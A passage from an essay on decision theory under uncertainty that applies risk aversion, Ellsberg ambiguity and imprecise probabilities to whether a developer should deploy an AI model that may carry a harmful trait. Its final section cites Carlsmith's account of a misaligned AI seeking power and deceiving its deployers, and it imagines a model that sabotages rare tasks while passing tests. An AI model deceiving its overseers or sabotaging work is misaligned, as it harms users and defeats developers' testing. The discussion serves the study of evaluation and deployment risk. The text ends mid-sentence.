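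Peirce's case also doesn't require all of expected utility theory. Both packs offer the same two outcomes, so the man only has to prefer a higher probability of the better one. The theory also gives a rule for weighing a small probability of a large loss against a large probability of a small gain, and people usually defend that part by appeal to the long run.

### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues at lunch. They could call one coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. The expected gain was $50.

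| Number of bets | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total | Probability of an overall loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | 50% | $100 |
| 10 | $500 | $474 | 17% | $1,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.04% | $10,000 |

Someone who makes a hundred bets loses money overall only if they win 33 or fewer, since 33 wins bring in $6,600 and 67 losses cost $6,700. The probability of winning so few is about 0.044%, or 1 in 2,300.

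The general result is the law of large numbers. If n independent trials each have expected value μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how far results typically fall from μ), then for any margin ε

P(the average differs from μ by ε or more) ≤ σ² / (nε²)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows. So a person who faces the same gamble often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value and do better by choosing gambles with higher expected values.

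The long-run argument for maximising expected utility needs independent trials and stakes small enough for the person to keep playing. Samuelson's bet offers an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If a hundred of these bets all depend on a single toss, the expected total is still $5,000, but there is an even chance of losing $10,000. Someone who starts with $100 and repeats the bet on independent tosses for as long as they can pay has about a 62% probability of going broke. Starting with $1,000 reduces this to about 0.8%.

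The number of trials has to be very large if the losses are rare and severe. Suppose a company makes 100 independent releases like the developer's, each with a 0.5% probability of harm. The expected total is 495, but there is a 39% probability that at least one release causes harm, and a single harmful release is enough to leave the company with a net loss (99 × 10 − 1000 = −10). Even after 1,000 releases, the probability of a net loss is about 3%. If the first harmful release would close the company, it may close before making that many.

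Even with enough trials, the law of large numbers makes it only highly probable that the average result will be close to the expected value. Some chance of failure remains, and as Samuelson put it, "Epsilon ain't zero." Anyone who asks why a 96% probability should guide a single draw can also ask why a 99.96% probability should guide a single series of a hundred tosses. The long-run argument is useful to a casino but gives someone making one irreversible decision no direct reason to maximise expected utility.

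### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

One of Samuelson's colleagues turned down the single bet because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain. But he offered to take a hundred such bets, since he would then be almost sure to come out ahead. Samuelson replied that nobody who maximises expected utility can reason like this if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they could reach during the series. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, such a person would be better off without the last one. They would therefore prefer 99 bets to 100, and by the same reasoning 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

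The condition about wealth is more demanding than it looks. Thoma calculates in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) that a person who meets it hardly cares about larger sums. Once they are $2,000 richer, another dollar is worth at most 0.2% as much to them as the last dollar they stood to lose on the first bet.

Suppose instead that the colleague has a more ordinary utility function, in which each dollar below his present wealth matters 2.5 times as much as each dollar above it. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = 25, so he accepts them. He maximises expected utility both times. Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply to him, because he would accept a single bet if he were $100 richer. Samuelson himself warned against extending his theorem to such people, and Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that they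 can consistently refuse one bet and accept a series.

That defence works only if the colleague keeps measuring his gains and losses from the same reference point. Tversky and Bar-Hillel write in *Risk* (1983) that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, and that moving it can reverse their preferences. If the colleague reset his reference point after each toss, he would turn down all hundred bets one at a time, even though he wanted the package.

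Samuelson thought that his colleague should have asked for smaller bets instead of more bets of the same size. A hundred bets that each risk $1 to win $2 have the same $50 expected gain as the original bet, but the probability of an overall loss is 0.044%, and the most he could lose is $100. Similarly, an insurance company protects its owners by dividing the risk among more of them. Insuring more ships without adding owners increases the possible loss to each owner. A developer can't divide up a release like this, because H is true of every copy of the model or of none.

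### Coming out ahead

The psychologist Lola Lopes objected in 1981 to judging short-run choices by their long-run averages. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds 50 cents to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. A seller who went by expected value would refuse to sell the game at any price. Lopes simulated 100 businesses that sold it for $100 per game, and after a million sales each, 90 were still in profit.

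Her point also supports Samuelson's colleague. A person who bets once has a 50% chance of losing money, while a person who bets a hundred times is very unlikely to lose money overall, so it seems reasonable to treat the two offers differently. In *When time is of the essence* (1996), Lopes suggests that people choose whichever option is more likely to leave them better off, in both single and repeated gambles.

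Lopes has a good objection to the long-run argument, but this rule, which Samuelson had already considered in his 1963 paper, would be a poor replacement for expected utility. Someone following it would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. They could also end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Gamble | With probability 51% | With probability 49% |
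|---|---|---|
| X | gain $1 | lose $100 |
| Y | nothing | nothing |
| Z | lose $1 | gain $100 |

X is more likely than not to beat Y, and Y is more likely than not to beat Z, but if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time. The rule would also be a bad one for the developer to follow. Deploying leaves things better whenever H is false, so the rule favours deployment at any probability of H below 50%, whether the possible loss is 1000 or a million.

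### Reasons that don't depend on repetition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides arguments for maximising expected utility into long-run arguments and representation theorems such as Savage's. The theorems concern whether a person's preferences are consistent with one another, so they apply to one-off choices.

They also suggest an answer to Peirce. Suppose the cards in each pack are numbered from 1 to 26, with cards 1 to 25 red in the first pack and only card 1 red in the second. Suppose also that the man will draw the same number whichever pack he chooses. Drawing from the first pack saves him whenever the second would have, and also if he draws any number from 2 to 25. If he is equally confident of each number, it doesn't matter how the numbers were assigned, and he has a reason, independent of other people and other draws, to prefer the first pack. Putnam could still ask why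 the man should be equally confident of each number on this one occasion, but taking that as basic assumes less than taking a general duty to follow the probabilities as basic.

For the developer, this kind of argument connects the release to simpler choices, such as the bet on the urn with ten red balls. It doesn't guarantee a good result, and it applies only to someone who accepts the axioms. Putnam rejects the axiom that people can rank any two options. Someone torn between a religious life and a life of pleasure may not prefer either, even after the life of pleasure is improved. A theorist who treats this as indifference could swap the options on the person's behalf until that person was worse off. Putnam replies that people want to make such choices themselves, so they needn't consent to the swaps.

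The long-run argument can also apply to different decisions considered together. Few people face the same gamble a hundred times, but everyone makes thousands of decisions about travel, food, money and work. If these are reasonably independent and none is large enough to outweigh the rest, someone who maximises expected utility each time will probably do better over a lifetime than someone who doesn't. An institution can pool many more decisions than one person can.

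Pooling gives the developer some reason to use expected utility for routine decisions, but less reason to use it for a release whose possible loss is a hundred times its possible gain. A government that sets one rule for every developer has a longer series of decisions, and so has something like Peirce's community. The government can rely on the average only if no single failure is bad enough to end the series.

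### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that people can be rational without maximising expected utility, and she proposes risk-weighted expected utility as an alternative. Briggs (2015), in a review of her book *Risk and Rationality*, stresses that she means it as an account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, points out that she allows people to maximise expected utility but denies that they have to.

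The theory starts from a different way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. List the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. Start with the worst, then add each step up, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that far:

EU = u₁ + Σ P(at least uⱼ) × (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁), for j from 2 to n

Buchak applies a function r to each of these probabilities:

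REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(at least uⱼ)) × (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁)

The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious person has r(p) = p². In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), she considers an act with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 4.8, but the cautious person values it at

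3 + 0.7² × (5 − 3) + 0.4² × (6 − 5) = 4.14

Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as imagining the gamble played twice independently and expecting the worse of the two results.

If money is a fair measure of utility, this person values Samuelson's single bet at −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25 and refuses it. They value two bets at −12.5, three at about 9.4 and a hundred at about 4,155. Buchak's theory therefore fits the colleague's preferences without assuming that he cares strangely little about larger sums.

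For the developer, the risk-weighted value of deploying is

−1000 + (1 − p)² × 1010

which is positive only if p is below about 0.50%. At p = 0.5% it is −0.07, so a developer with this attitude to risk holds the model back, although deploying has an expected utility of 4.95. With r(p) = p³ the break-even probability falls to about 0.33%. But a developer who maximises expected utility and values a harmful release at −2000 also has a break-even probability of about 0.50%. In a single decision with two outcomes, greater caution and a worse view of the harm lead to the same choice. The theory permits the developer to be more cautious, but doesn't fix how cautious to be.

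Pettigrew objects that expected utilities are better estimates of what acts turn out to be worth. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays 100 if it lands tails. Expected utility values each bet at 50, while Buchak's cautious person values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 50² + 50² = 5000 for expected utility and 75² + 25² = 6250 for the cautious person. Buchak replies that decision theory is supposed to rank acts, not forecast their results, and that a cautious person cares more about being right when things go badly. The objection also depends on squaring the errors, since the absolute errors add up to 100 in both cases.

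### When one choice leads to another

A more serious objection concerns sequences of choices. Suppose the cautious developer gives H a probability of 2%, and can run a very strict test that only 2% of harmful models and 10% of harmless ones pass. After a pass, the probability of H is about 0.41%, and deploying has a risk-weighted value of about 1.8. So after a pass the developer will want to deploy. But before the test, the plan to deploy on a pass has a value of

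−1000 + 0.9996² × 1000 + 0.098² × 10 ≈ −0.70

which is worse than the 0 from simply holding the model back. (The plan's expected utility is 0.58.) If the developer foresees deploying on a pass, they will refuse the test even if it is free. They will refuse it even if someone pays them a bonus worth 0.1 to run it. Yet if they took the bonus and then held the model back whatever the result, they would be 0.1 better off for certain.

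Briggs makes a similar objection with a different example, arguing that it is irrational to follow one course when another available course is certain to be better. Buchak's answer depends on what a person is. If each decision belongs to the person as they are at that moment, the better course was never available, because the developer today can't choose what the developer will do after the test. The result is unfortunate, but neither the earlier nor the later developer has been irrational, just as two people can each act sensibly and both end up worse off. If decisions belong to a person over time, the developer can choose a whole plan and stick to it, taking the bonus and keeping the model in the laboratory even after a pass has made them want to release it.

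Thoma argues that sticking to plans creates a different problem for Buchak. Suppose the choice between cycling to work and taking an unreliable train has the same utilities as Samuelson's bet. A cautious person who plans two days at a time will cycle on both, while one who plans three days at a time will take the train on all three. Thoma thinks people should try to choose as they would if they considered all their decisions together. For small gambles, this makes the cautious person behave almost exactly like someone who maximises expected utility. But if people may plan over any period they like, Buchak's theory gives them very little guidance.

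This reply works best for small choices such as lunches and train journeys. A possible loss of 1,000 from a release won't average out against a developer's other decisions if those are all small. But suppose the developer also runs other, independent risks whose combined result follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000. Releasing the model at p = 0.5% then adds about 3.6 to the risk-weighted value of everything the developer does, whereas the release considered alone has a risk-weighted value of −0.07. A cautious developer could therefore release the model if it considers the release together with its other risks, but withhold the same model if it considers the release alone.

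## Deciding when the evidence does not fix a number

So far the developer has had a single probability for H, such as 0.5% or 2%. But the evidence about a trained model may not support any particular figure, and perhaps the developer can say only that p lies between 0.1% and 5%. The break-even value of 0.99% falls inside that range. Deploying the model has an expected utility of about +9.0 at the bottom of the range and −40.5 at the top.

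### The weight of evidence

Two people can hold the same probability on very different amounts of evidence. One has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and gives heads 50% on the next toss. The other has a bent coin that nobody has tossed, and also says 50%, because nothing they know favours either side. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its "weight". New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. He thought we can compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases.

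A single credence doesn't show how much evidence supports it, but a person's other credences can. For example, under Carnap's formula with λ = 2, seeing the next toss land heads raises the credence in heads from 50% to 50.5% for the well-tested coin and from 50% to 67% for the bent coin.

This works less well for H. Suppose two developers both give H a probability of 2%, one after a year of investigation and the other on a guess. If both models pass the test from the earlier example, both developers should move to 0.43%. But they differ in what they could still learn, because the first has probably run the most informative tests already and the second has hardly started. So weight matters more for deciding whether to wait than for deciding what to do today.

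### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921, the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Roulette is the usual example of risk. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) write in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that intelligence analysts almost never face risk in this sense, because they work from incomplete information that fits several explanations.

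Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty concerns how much the decision-maker knows, while the distinction between physical and evidential probability concerns what a probability is. The bent coin has some physical chance of landing heads when tossed, but nobody knows what it is, so a bet on it involves uncertainty. If 3 of 200 sealed boxes contain a ring and nothing distinguishes the boxes, someone betting on one of them has about as good a basis for 1.5% as a gambler has for the odds at roulette, even though that box already either contains a ring or doesn't.

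H is a case of uncertainty rather than risk, in Knight's sense, because nobody has good statistics on models like this one, not because training is over.

### Ellsberg's urn

Savage's theory does not allow for Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, since anyone who satisfies the postulates acts as if they had a precise probability for everything. The best-known challenge to the theory is Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

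An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| Bet 2 | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| Bet 3 | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Bet 4 | £0 | £100 | £100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Each time they choose the bet for which they know the number of winning balls (30 for bet 1, 60 for bet 4). But if they are maximising expected utility, preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means that

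P(red) > P(black)

and preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

which simplifies to P(black) > P(red). No probability function satisfies both conditions. Buchak's theory can't explain the choices with a single probability function either, because when there are only two possible prizes, her cautious person still takes whichever bet is more likely to win.

The choices also violate Savage's separability condition. Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do bets 3 and 4. If we ignore yellow, the two comparisons are identical.

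Ellsberg regarded this behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He thought people in ambiguous situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the pattern a robust feature of many subjects' choices, though some experiments suggest that it is rarer than people usually think.

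Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a less flattering explanation. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet may know something, so people learn to distrust odds that somebody could have manipulated. They carry this habit over to the urn. Howard Raiffa suggested guarding against a rigged urn by tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. The probability of winning is then ½ × P(black) + ½ × P(yellow) = 1/3, the same as for red, whatever the urn contains. Someone who can choose the colour therefore has a good reason not to fear the urn. The developer has no such protection, because nobody can toss a coin to decide whether the trait will count as harmful.

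### Sets of probabilities

Under imprecise probability, a set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs. For Ellsberg's urn, every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the functions differ in how they divide the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow. When new evidence arrives, the person conditions each function on it separately. An interval such as "0 to 2/3 for black" is a convenient summary, but it leaves out some of what the functions have in common, such as that black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3.

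Supporters of this approach think it applies even to reasoners with unlimited computing power. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a good statement of their case before arguing against it. A stranger in the street pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should one be that the next object is toothpaste? No statistics apply, and the case has no symmetry to which one could apply a principle of indifference. The evidence itself seems too unspecific to support 54% over 18%, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

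The width of the interval might also measure Keynes's weight, with more evidence giving a narrower interval. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes’s 'Weight of arguments'*, defends a measure of this kind, which he takes from Henry Kyburg. But when evidence conflicts, the interval may stay wide even though there is more evidence, as when one reliable witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one says that it favours tails.

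### Three rules for one release

A set of probabilities gives a set of expected utilities, so the developer needs a further rule to reach a decision.

| Rule | Result for p between 0.1% and 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the act with the best worst-case expected utility | Deploy −40.5, hold back 0 | Hold back |
| Permit any act that is best on some function in the set | Deploying is best below 0.99%, holding back above it | Either |
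| Average the set into one number | At 2.55%, deploying is worth −15.8 | Hold back |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the worst-case rule in 1989. The rule fits the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. It favours bet 1, which is worth £33 on every probability function in the set, over bet 2, which is worth nothing if there are no black balls. It also favours bet 4, which is worth £67 on every function, over bet 3, which could be worth as little as £33. The rule still ranks every pair of acts, but people who follow it give up the independence axiom.

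Isaac Levi gave up the complete ranking instead. Under his rule, an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the set. Both of the developer's acts are permissible, so the rule alone leaves the choice between them open. Levi allowed people to add conditions based on their values. A developer who cares most about avoiding disaster could therefore use the worst case to choose.

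Averaging lets the developer use ordinary expected utility again, but it also brings back the problem with the cubes. Spreading confidence evenly over the percentages from 0.1% to 5% gives an average of 2.55%. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as 2% to 4%, gives about 1.25%. Both averages are above the break-even value. If the only candidates are the two ends of the range, the developer should deploy only if the lower one is at least 4.5 times as plausible as the upper one, and the developer can't tell whether it is from the range alone.

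Taking the midpoint of each interval separately is even worse. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty, and a detective's set of probability functions includes, for each suspect, one that assigns 100% to that suspect's guilt. Each suspect's interval then runs from 0% to 100%, with a midpoint of 50%, and the three midpoints add up to 150%. Averaging whole functions avoids this and gives each suspect a probability of one third.

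The rules can also disagree more sharply than they do about the release. Suppose that blocking neither shaft would save only four of the ten miners, and that the rescuers' probability for shaft A ranges from 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, they should block neither, since blocking either shaft might save nobody. But at every probability, blocking the likelier shaft saves at least five miners in expectation, so Levi's rule excludes blocking neither. Maximality, a more lenient criterion, excludes an act only if a single alternative beats it on every probability function in the set. It permits blocking neither, because blocking A is worse than blocking neither on some functions and blocking B is worse on others. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares these criteria with several others and uses a numerical example to show how they differ.

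### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga argues that no rule of this kind is acceptable and that perfectly rational people must therefore have precise probabilities. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other. The person knows in advance that both are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between.

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
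| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

Suppose the person's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A is then worth anything from +$12.50 to −$5, and bet B anything from −$7.50 to +$10. Under Levi's rule, the person may refuse A, because it is a bad bet if H is more than 60% probable, and may then refuse B, because it is a bad bet if H is less than 40% probable. They would then get nothing, although taking both bets would have guaranteed them $5. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both, since no number is both above 60% and below 40%.

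The developer could make the same mistake. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs 6 and pays 1010 if the model has the trait. Deploying with the policy is worth 4 whether or not H is true. Yet a developer whose probabilities for H range from 0.1% to 5% could refuse to deploy because H might be too probable, and refuse the policy because H might be too improbable. The example assumes that a payment can make up for the harm. If it can't, nobody can sell the developer the second bet, and Elga's trap doesn't arise.

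Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets. A person could always bet as if the probability were the midpoint of their range. But someone who thinks no exact probability is reasonable has just as much reason to object to an exact price, such as $45 for a $100 ticket. Refusing bet A could instead narrow the range to 60–80%, so that the person then accepts bet B. By the same logic, putting on a rain poncho would have to make someone confident of rain, even though their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Or the person could plan to accept B if they refuse A. Elga replies that B's possible gains and losses are the same whether or not the person was offered A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently. Buchak's developer faced the same question about sticking to a plan.

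Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defended imprecision against this argument by showing that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Elga agreed in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that the worst-case rule is one of them. Someone who follows this rule can foresee that if they accept A, they will also accept B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone could lose money. If they refuse A, they will refuse B too and gain nothing, so they accept A.

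Another problem with the worst-case rule, which Elga also notes, is that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by Roger White shows how. Someone takes a claim X about which you know nothing, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin, writes the other on the tails side, and paints over the rest so that you can't tell which side is heads. They toss the coin and cover it. Your probability for heads is 50%, so a £40 ticket that pays £100 on heads has an expected gain of £10. Now they uncover the coin and you see "X". The coin has landed heads if and only if X is true, so your probability for heads now ranges from 0 to 1, as your probability for X does. You would have the same range if you saw "not X". The worst-case rule now tells you to refuse the ticket, because at the bottom of that range you are certain to lose £40.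 Before the coin is uncovered, you would therefore pay up to £10 to keep it covered until you had bought the ticket. This makes the rule awkward for developers, who depend on tests to find harmful traits.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that refusing both bets can be permissible. They say that his argument, if it worked, would also rule out incommensurable goods, such as Putnam's religious life and life of pleasure. Their reply is persuasive when someone doesn't know that the second bet is coming, but less so in Elga's own case, where the person knows about both bets and could consider them together.

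Even if Elga is right, his view does not determine which number the developer should use. He allows that the same evidence may make several precise probabilities reasonable. The developer would have to settle on one, but it could be 0.5% or 2%.

### The house in Abbottabad

In spring 2011, American officials had to decide what to do about a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, intelligence officers found it by following a man who they thought had once carried messages for Osama bin Laden. The man had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". But the compound could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a wealthy recluse.

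In Friedman and Zeckhauser's account of the discussions, the CIA team leader put the probability that bin Laden lived in the Abbottabad compound as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people were at about 80%, and some were as low as 40% or even 30%. President Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information. He later called it a 55/45 situation on television, though WUSF (2014) notes that in other accounts he considered it basically 50-50.

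Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president should have received one number. Suppose two urns look the same, but one has 40% red balls and the other 80%. The probability of drawing red from an urn picked at random is 60%. Likewise, if estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally plausible, the right figure is their average, 69%. More credible estimates should count for more. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" told to be sceptical, so it deserved less weight, but the team leader may have become too attached to the theory. These judgments matter because leaving out only the 40% raises the average to about 78%, while leaving out only the 95% lowers it to 60%.

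Averaging makes sense only if the analysts have the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% probability that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns about secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns about unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should assign a higher probability than either analyst. If the two facts are independent given what the country intends, Bayes' theorem gives about 84%. In the Abbottabad case, Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that their differences came from past experience. His own caution came from the mistaken judgments about Iraq's weapons.

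Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that Obama's 50% gave too much weight to the low estimates. They accept that he could be cautious, but think caution should affect how he valued a failed raid, not how probable he thought one was. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama meant to put the odds at 50/50. If Kay is right, Obama was saying that he didn't know and had to decide anyway.

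The argument for averaging has a gap. Someone who judges two estimates equally plausible should act on the midpoint, but Friedman and Zeckhauser extend this to people who have no information about which part of a range is more plausible. Having no view is different from judging the parts equally plausible. Their extension applies the principle of indifference again, this time to estimates instead of outcomes. This probably made little difference for Abbottabad, because Obama ordered the raid on a probability of around 50% and would presumably have made the same decision at any figure from 50% to 95%.

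### What to report

Friedman and Zeckhauser's more useful proposal is that analysts report, alongside the number, how far it might move in response to new information, which they call its responsiveness. In one of their hypothetical cases, the probability that bin Laden is in the compound is 70%, and another month's work will leave it at 60%, 70% or 80%. In another case it is also 70%, but the month's work has a 35% chance of proving he is there, a 15% chance of proving he isn't, and a 50% chance of changing nothing.

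Suppose a successful raid is worth 100 and a raid on the wrong house −100. Raiding now is worth 40 in both cases. In the first case, waiting adds nothing, because the president would order the raid even at 60%. In the second case, waiting raises the value to 0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.5 × 40 = 55, a gain of 15 minus any loss from the delay and the risk that bin Laden leaves. The president couldn't have known which case he was in from a range of 60% to 80% alone.

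A range represents thin evidence more accurately than a figure like 2.55%, which suggests that someone has measured something. But the ends of the range are often no easier to defend than a single figure. Under the worst-case rule, the decision about the model depends only on whether the top of the range is above or below 0.99%. A developer who wants to release the model then has a reason to argue for a lower top, just as they would otherwise argue for a lower p.

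Acting on a wide range of probabilities can also lose expected utility. If the evidence supported 0.1%, the worst-case rule would stop the release and lose the developer about 9 in expected utility. Levi's rule avoids that loss by permitting both acts, but commercial pressure may then determine the choice. Averaging always gives an answer, though it can badly overstate small risks. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that if "remote" means anything from 0 to 10%, a reader who uses the midpoint will take it to mean 5%, even when the analyst meant one in a million.

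The best use of a range may be to show which tests are worth running. If the model passes the test described earlier, the range of 0.1% to 5% falls to between about 0.02% and 1.1%. The worst-case rule still requires holding the model back, Levi's rule still permits either act, and the average now favours deployment. If the model then passes a second, independent test, the top of the range falls to about 0.23%, and all three rules permit deployment. Testing wouldn't help a developer who began with a range from 0 to 1, because conditioning leaves both ends where they are, however many tests the model passes. A second test would also help little if it tended to miss the same harmful models as the first, because the top of the range would stay close to 1.1%.

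## What is uncertain about one AI model

So far, p has been the probability that this model has the trait. But people who ask for "the probability that the model is unsafe" may want one of two other numbers, and strong evidence about one of the three can be very weak evidence about the others.

### Three numbers behind one phrase

One of these numbers is the failure rate, the share of uses in which the model does something harmful, given a stated distribution of inputs. The model's weights are fixed, but users' requests vary, and most language models also generate their words partly at random. The failure rate can therefore be interpreted well as a frequency or a long-run propensity.

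Someone might instead want the share of similar training runs that would produce a model with the trait. Training has random elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A developer with enough money could repeat the training many times and count the harmful models. This share is a propensity of the training process, like the fuse machine's 2% fault rate, and it too depends on the choice of reference class.

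The developer's own p is neither of these but an evidential probability.

| Number | Example | Reading that fits | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of this model | 1 in 2,000 uses | Frequency or long-run propensity | Different users or tasks |
| Share of similar training runs that produce the trait | 1 in 50 runs | Propensity of the training process | A different way of training |
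| Probability that this model has the trait | 0.43% | Evidential probability | New evidence about this model |

All three examples could be correct for the same model. If 2% of such training runs produce the trait, and this model has passed the test from the earlier example, the probability that it has the trait is 0.43%. The failures in 1 of 2,000 uses might be ordinary mistakes unrelated to the trait. A model with the trait could have a lower failure rate than a harmless one if it makes fewer ordinary mistakes and sabotages only one task in 100,000.

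The other two numbers also matter to the deployment decision. A known share of training runs would be a good starting value for p, before there is any evidence about this particular model. The failure rate affects the utilities, because it helps determine how much damage a model with the trait would do and how useful a harmless one would be.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws a related distinction between what a system is like and what its deployers believe about it. He imagines a laboratory or government deciding whether to deploy a misaligned AI system, meaning one that will meet inputs in use on which it seeks power in ways nobody intended. He argues that the decision-makers may deploy it because they think misalignment is very unlikely. They may have done little testing or failed to foresee how people would use the system, or the system may have deceived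 them. They may also deploy it because a misaligned system can still bring its owners profit or prestige for a while.

So a low p is compatible with a harmful model, just as the underwriter's 2% could be right for a ship that had sunk.

Whether a system is misaligned in Carlsmith's sense is only partly settled at release, because it depends on which inputs the system will receive. The same weights could count as misaligned with one set of customers and not with another. At release, there could still be a physical chance between 0 and 1 that the system will receive an input that triggers misaligned behavior. H, by contrast, concerns a disposition, which the model has or lacks even if it never has occasion to act on it.

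### What the developer can learn from the weights

H is uncertain because it is a claim about the model's responses to more inputs than anyone can try. The developer has a complete copy of the model and can run it on any input, and the weights determine how probable each response to that input is. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

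Understanding how the model works might make it unnecessary to try every input. Carlsmith points out that engineers design bridges and planes part by part, using physical principles that also let them predict how the finished thing will behave. AI developers choose a model's size, general structure and training procedure, but have to experiment on the result to find out what it knows and how it is likely to act. Research on the inner workings of models may make their behavior easier to predict. Carlsmith doubts it would remove the difficulty entirely, because an agent that plans much better than people do could be hard to predict even for someone who understood its mechanism.

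The weights are more useful for estimating the probability of rare outputs. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the model will give that response one time in a million on average. A tester with the weights can calculate this without sampling a million responses.

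Suppose two models each answer 1,000 test prompts without giving a forbidden response. If the computed probability of a forbidden response averages 1 in 5,000 for one model and 1 in a billion for the other, the first is much more dangerous, though their test records are identical. But the calculation requires a list of forbidden responses, which is easy to make for the ways of writing a particular password and hard to make for sabotage, because sabotage can take countless forms.

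Testers can also concentrate on rare kinds of input. Suppose only 1 request in 10,000 gives the model access to a payment system, and the developer is worried about theft. A thousand randomly chosen requests would probably include no payment requests. If the developer instead tests 1,000 payment requests and sees no theft, the rate of theft among such requests is probably below 0.3%, so theft on payment requests probably occurs in fewer than 3 in 10 million of all requests. Random testing would take about 10 million clean tests to reach the same conclusion. But targeted testing works only for dangers the developer has thought of.

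### What a clean test record shows

The 0.3% comes from a simple rule. If a model's failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent uses is

(1 − f)^n

The probability of n uses without a failure is 5% when the failure rate f is about 3/n. So if a model completes 1,000 uses without a failure, a 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the probability of 1,000 uses without a failure would be below 5%.

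With a bound of 0.3%, a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests with no failures.

The 95% is also not a probability that the rate is below 0.3%. To calculate that probability, the developer has to start with probabilities for the possible rates. If all rates between 0 and 1 are equally probable at the start, the bound is again almost exactly 3/n. Different starting probabilities can give very different answers.

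Suppose the developer considers only two possibilities and gives each 50%. Either the model never fails, or it fails once in 1,000 uses on average. A model that never fails is certain to pass 1,000 tests, while one that fails once in 1,000 uses has a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of passing them all. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the model never fails is

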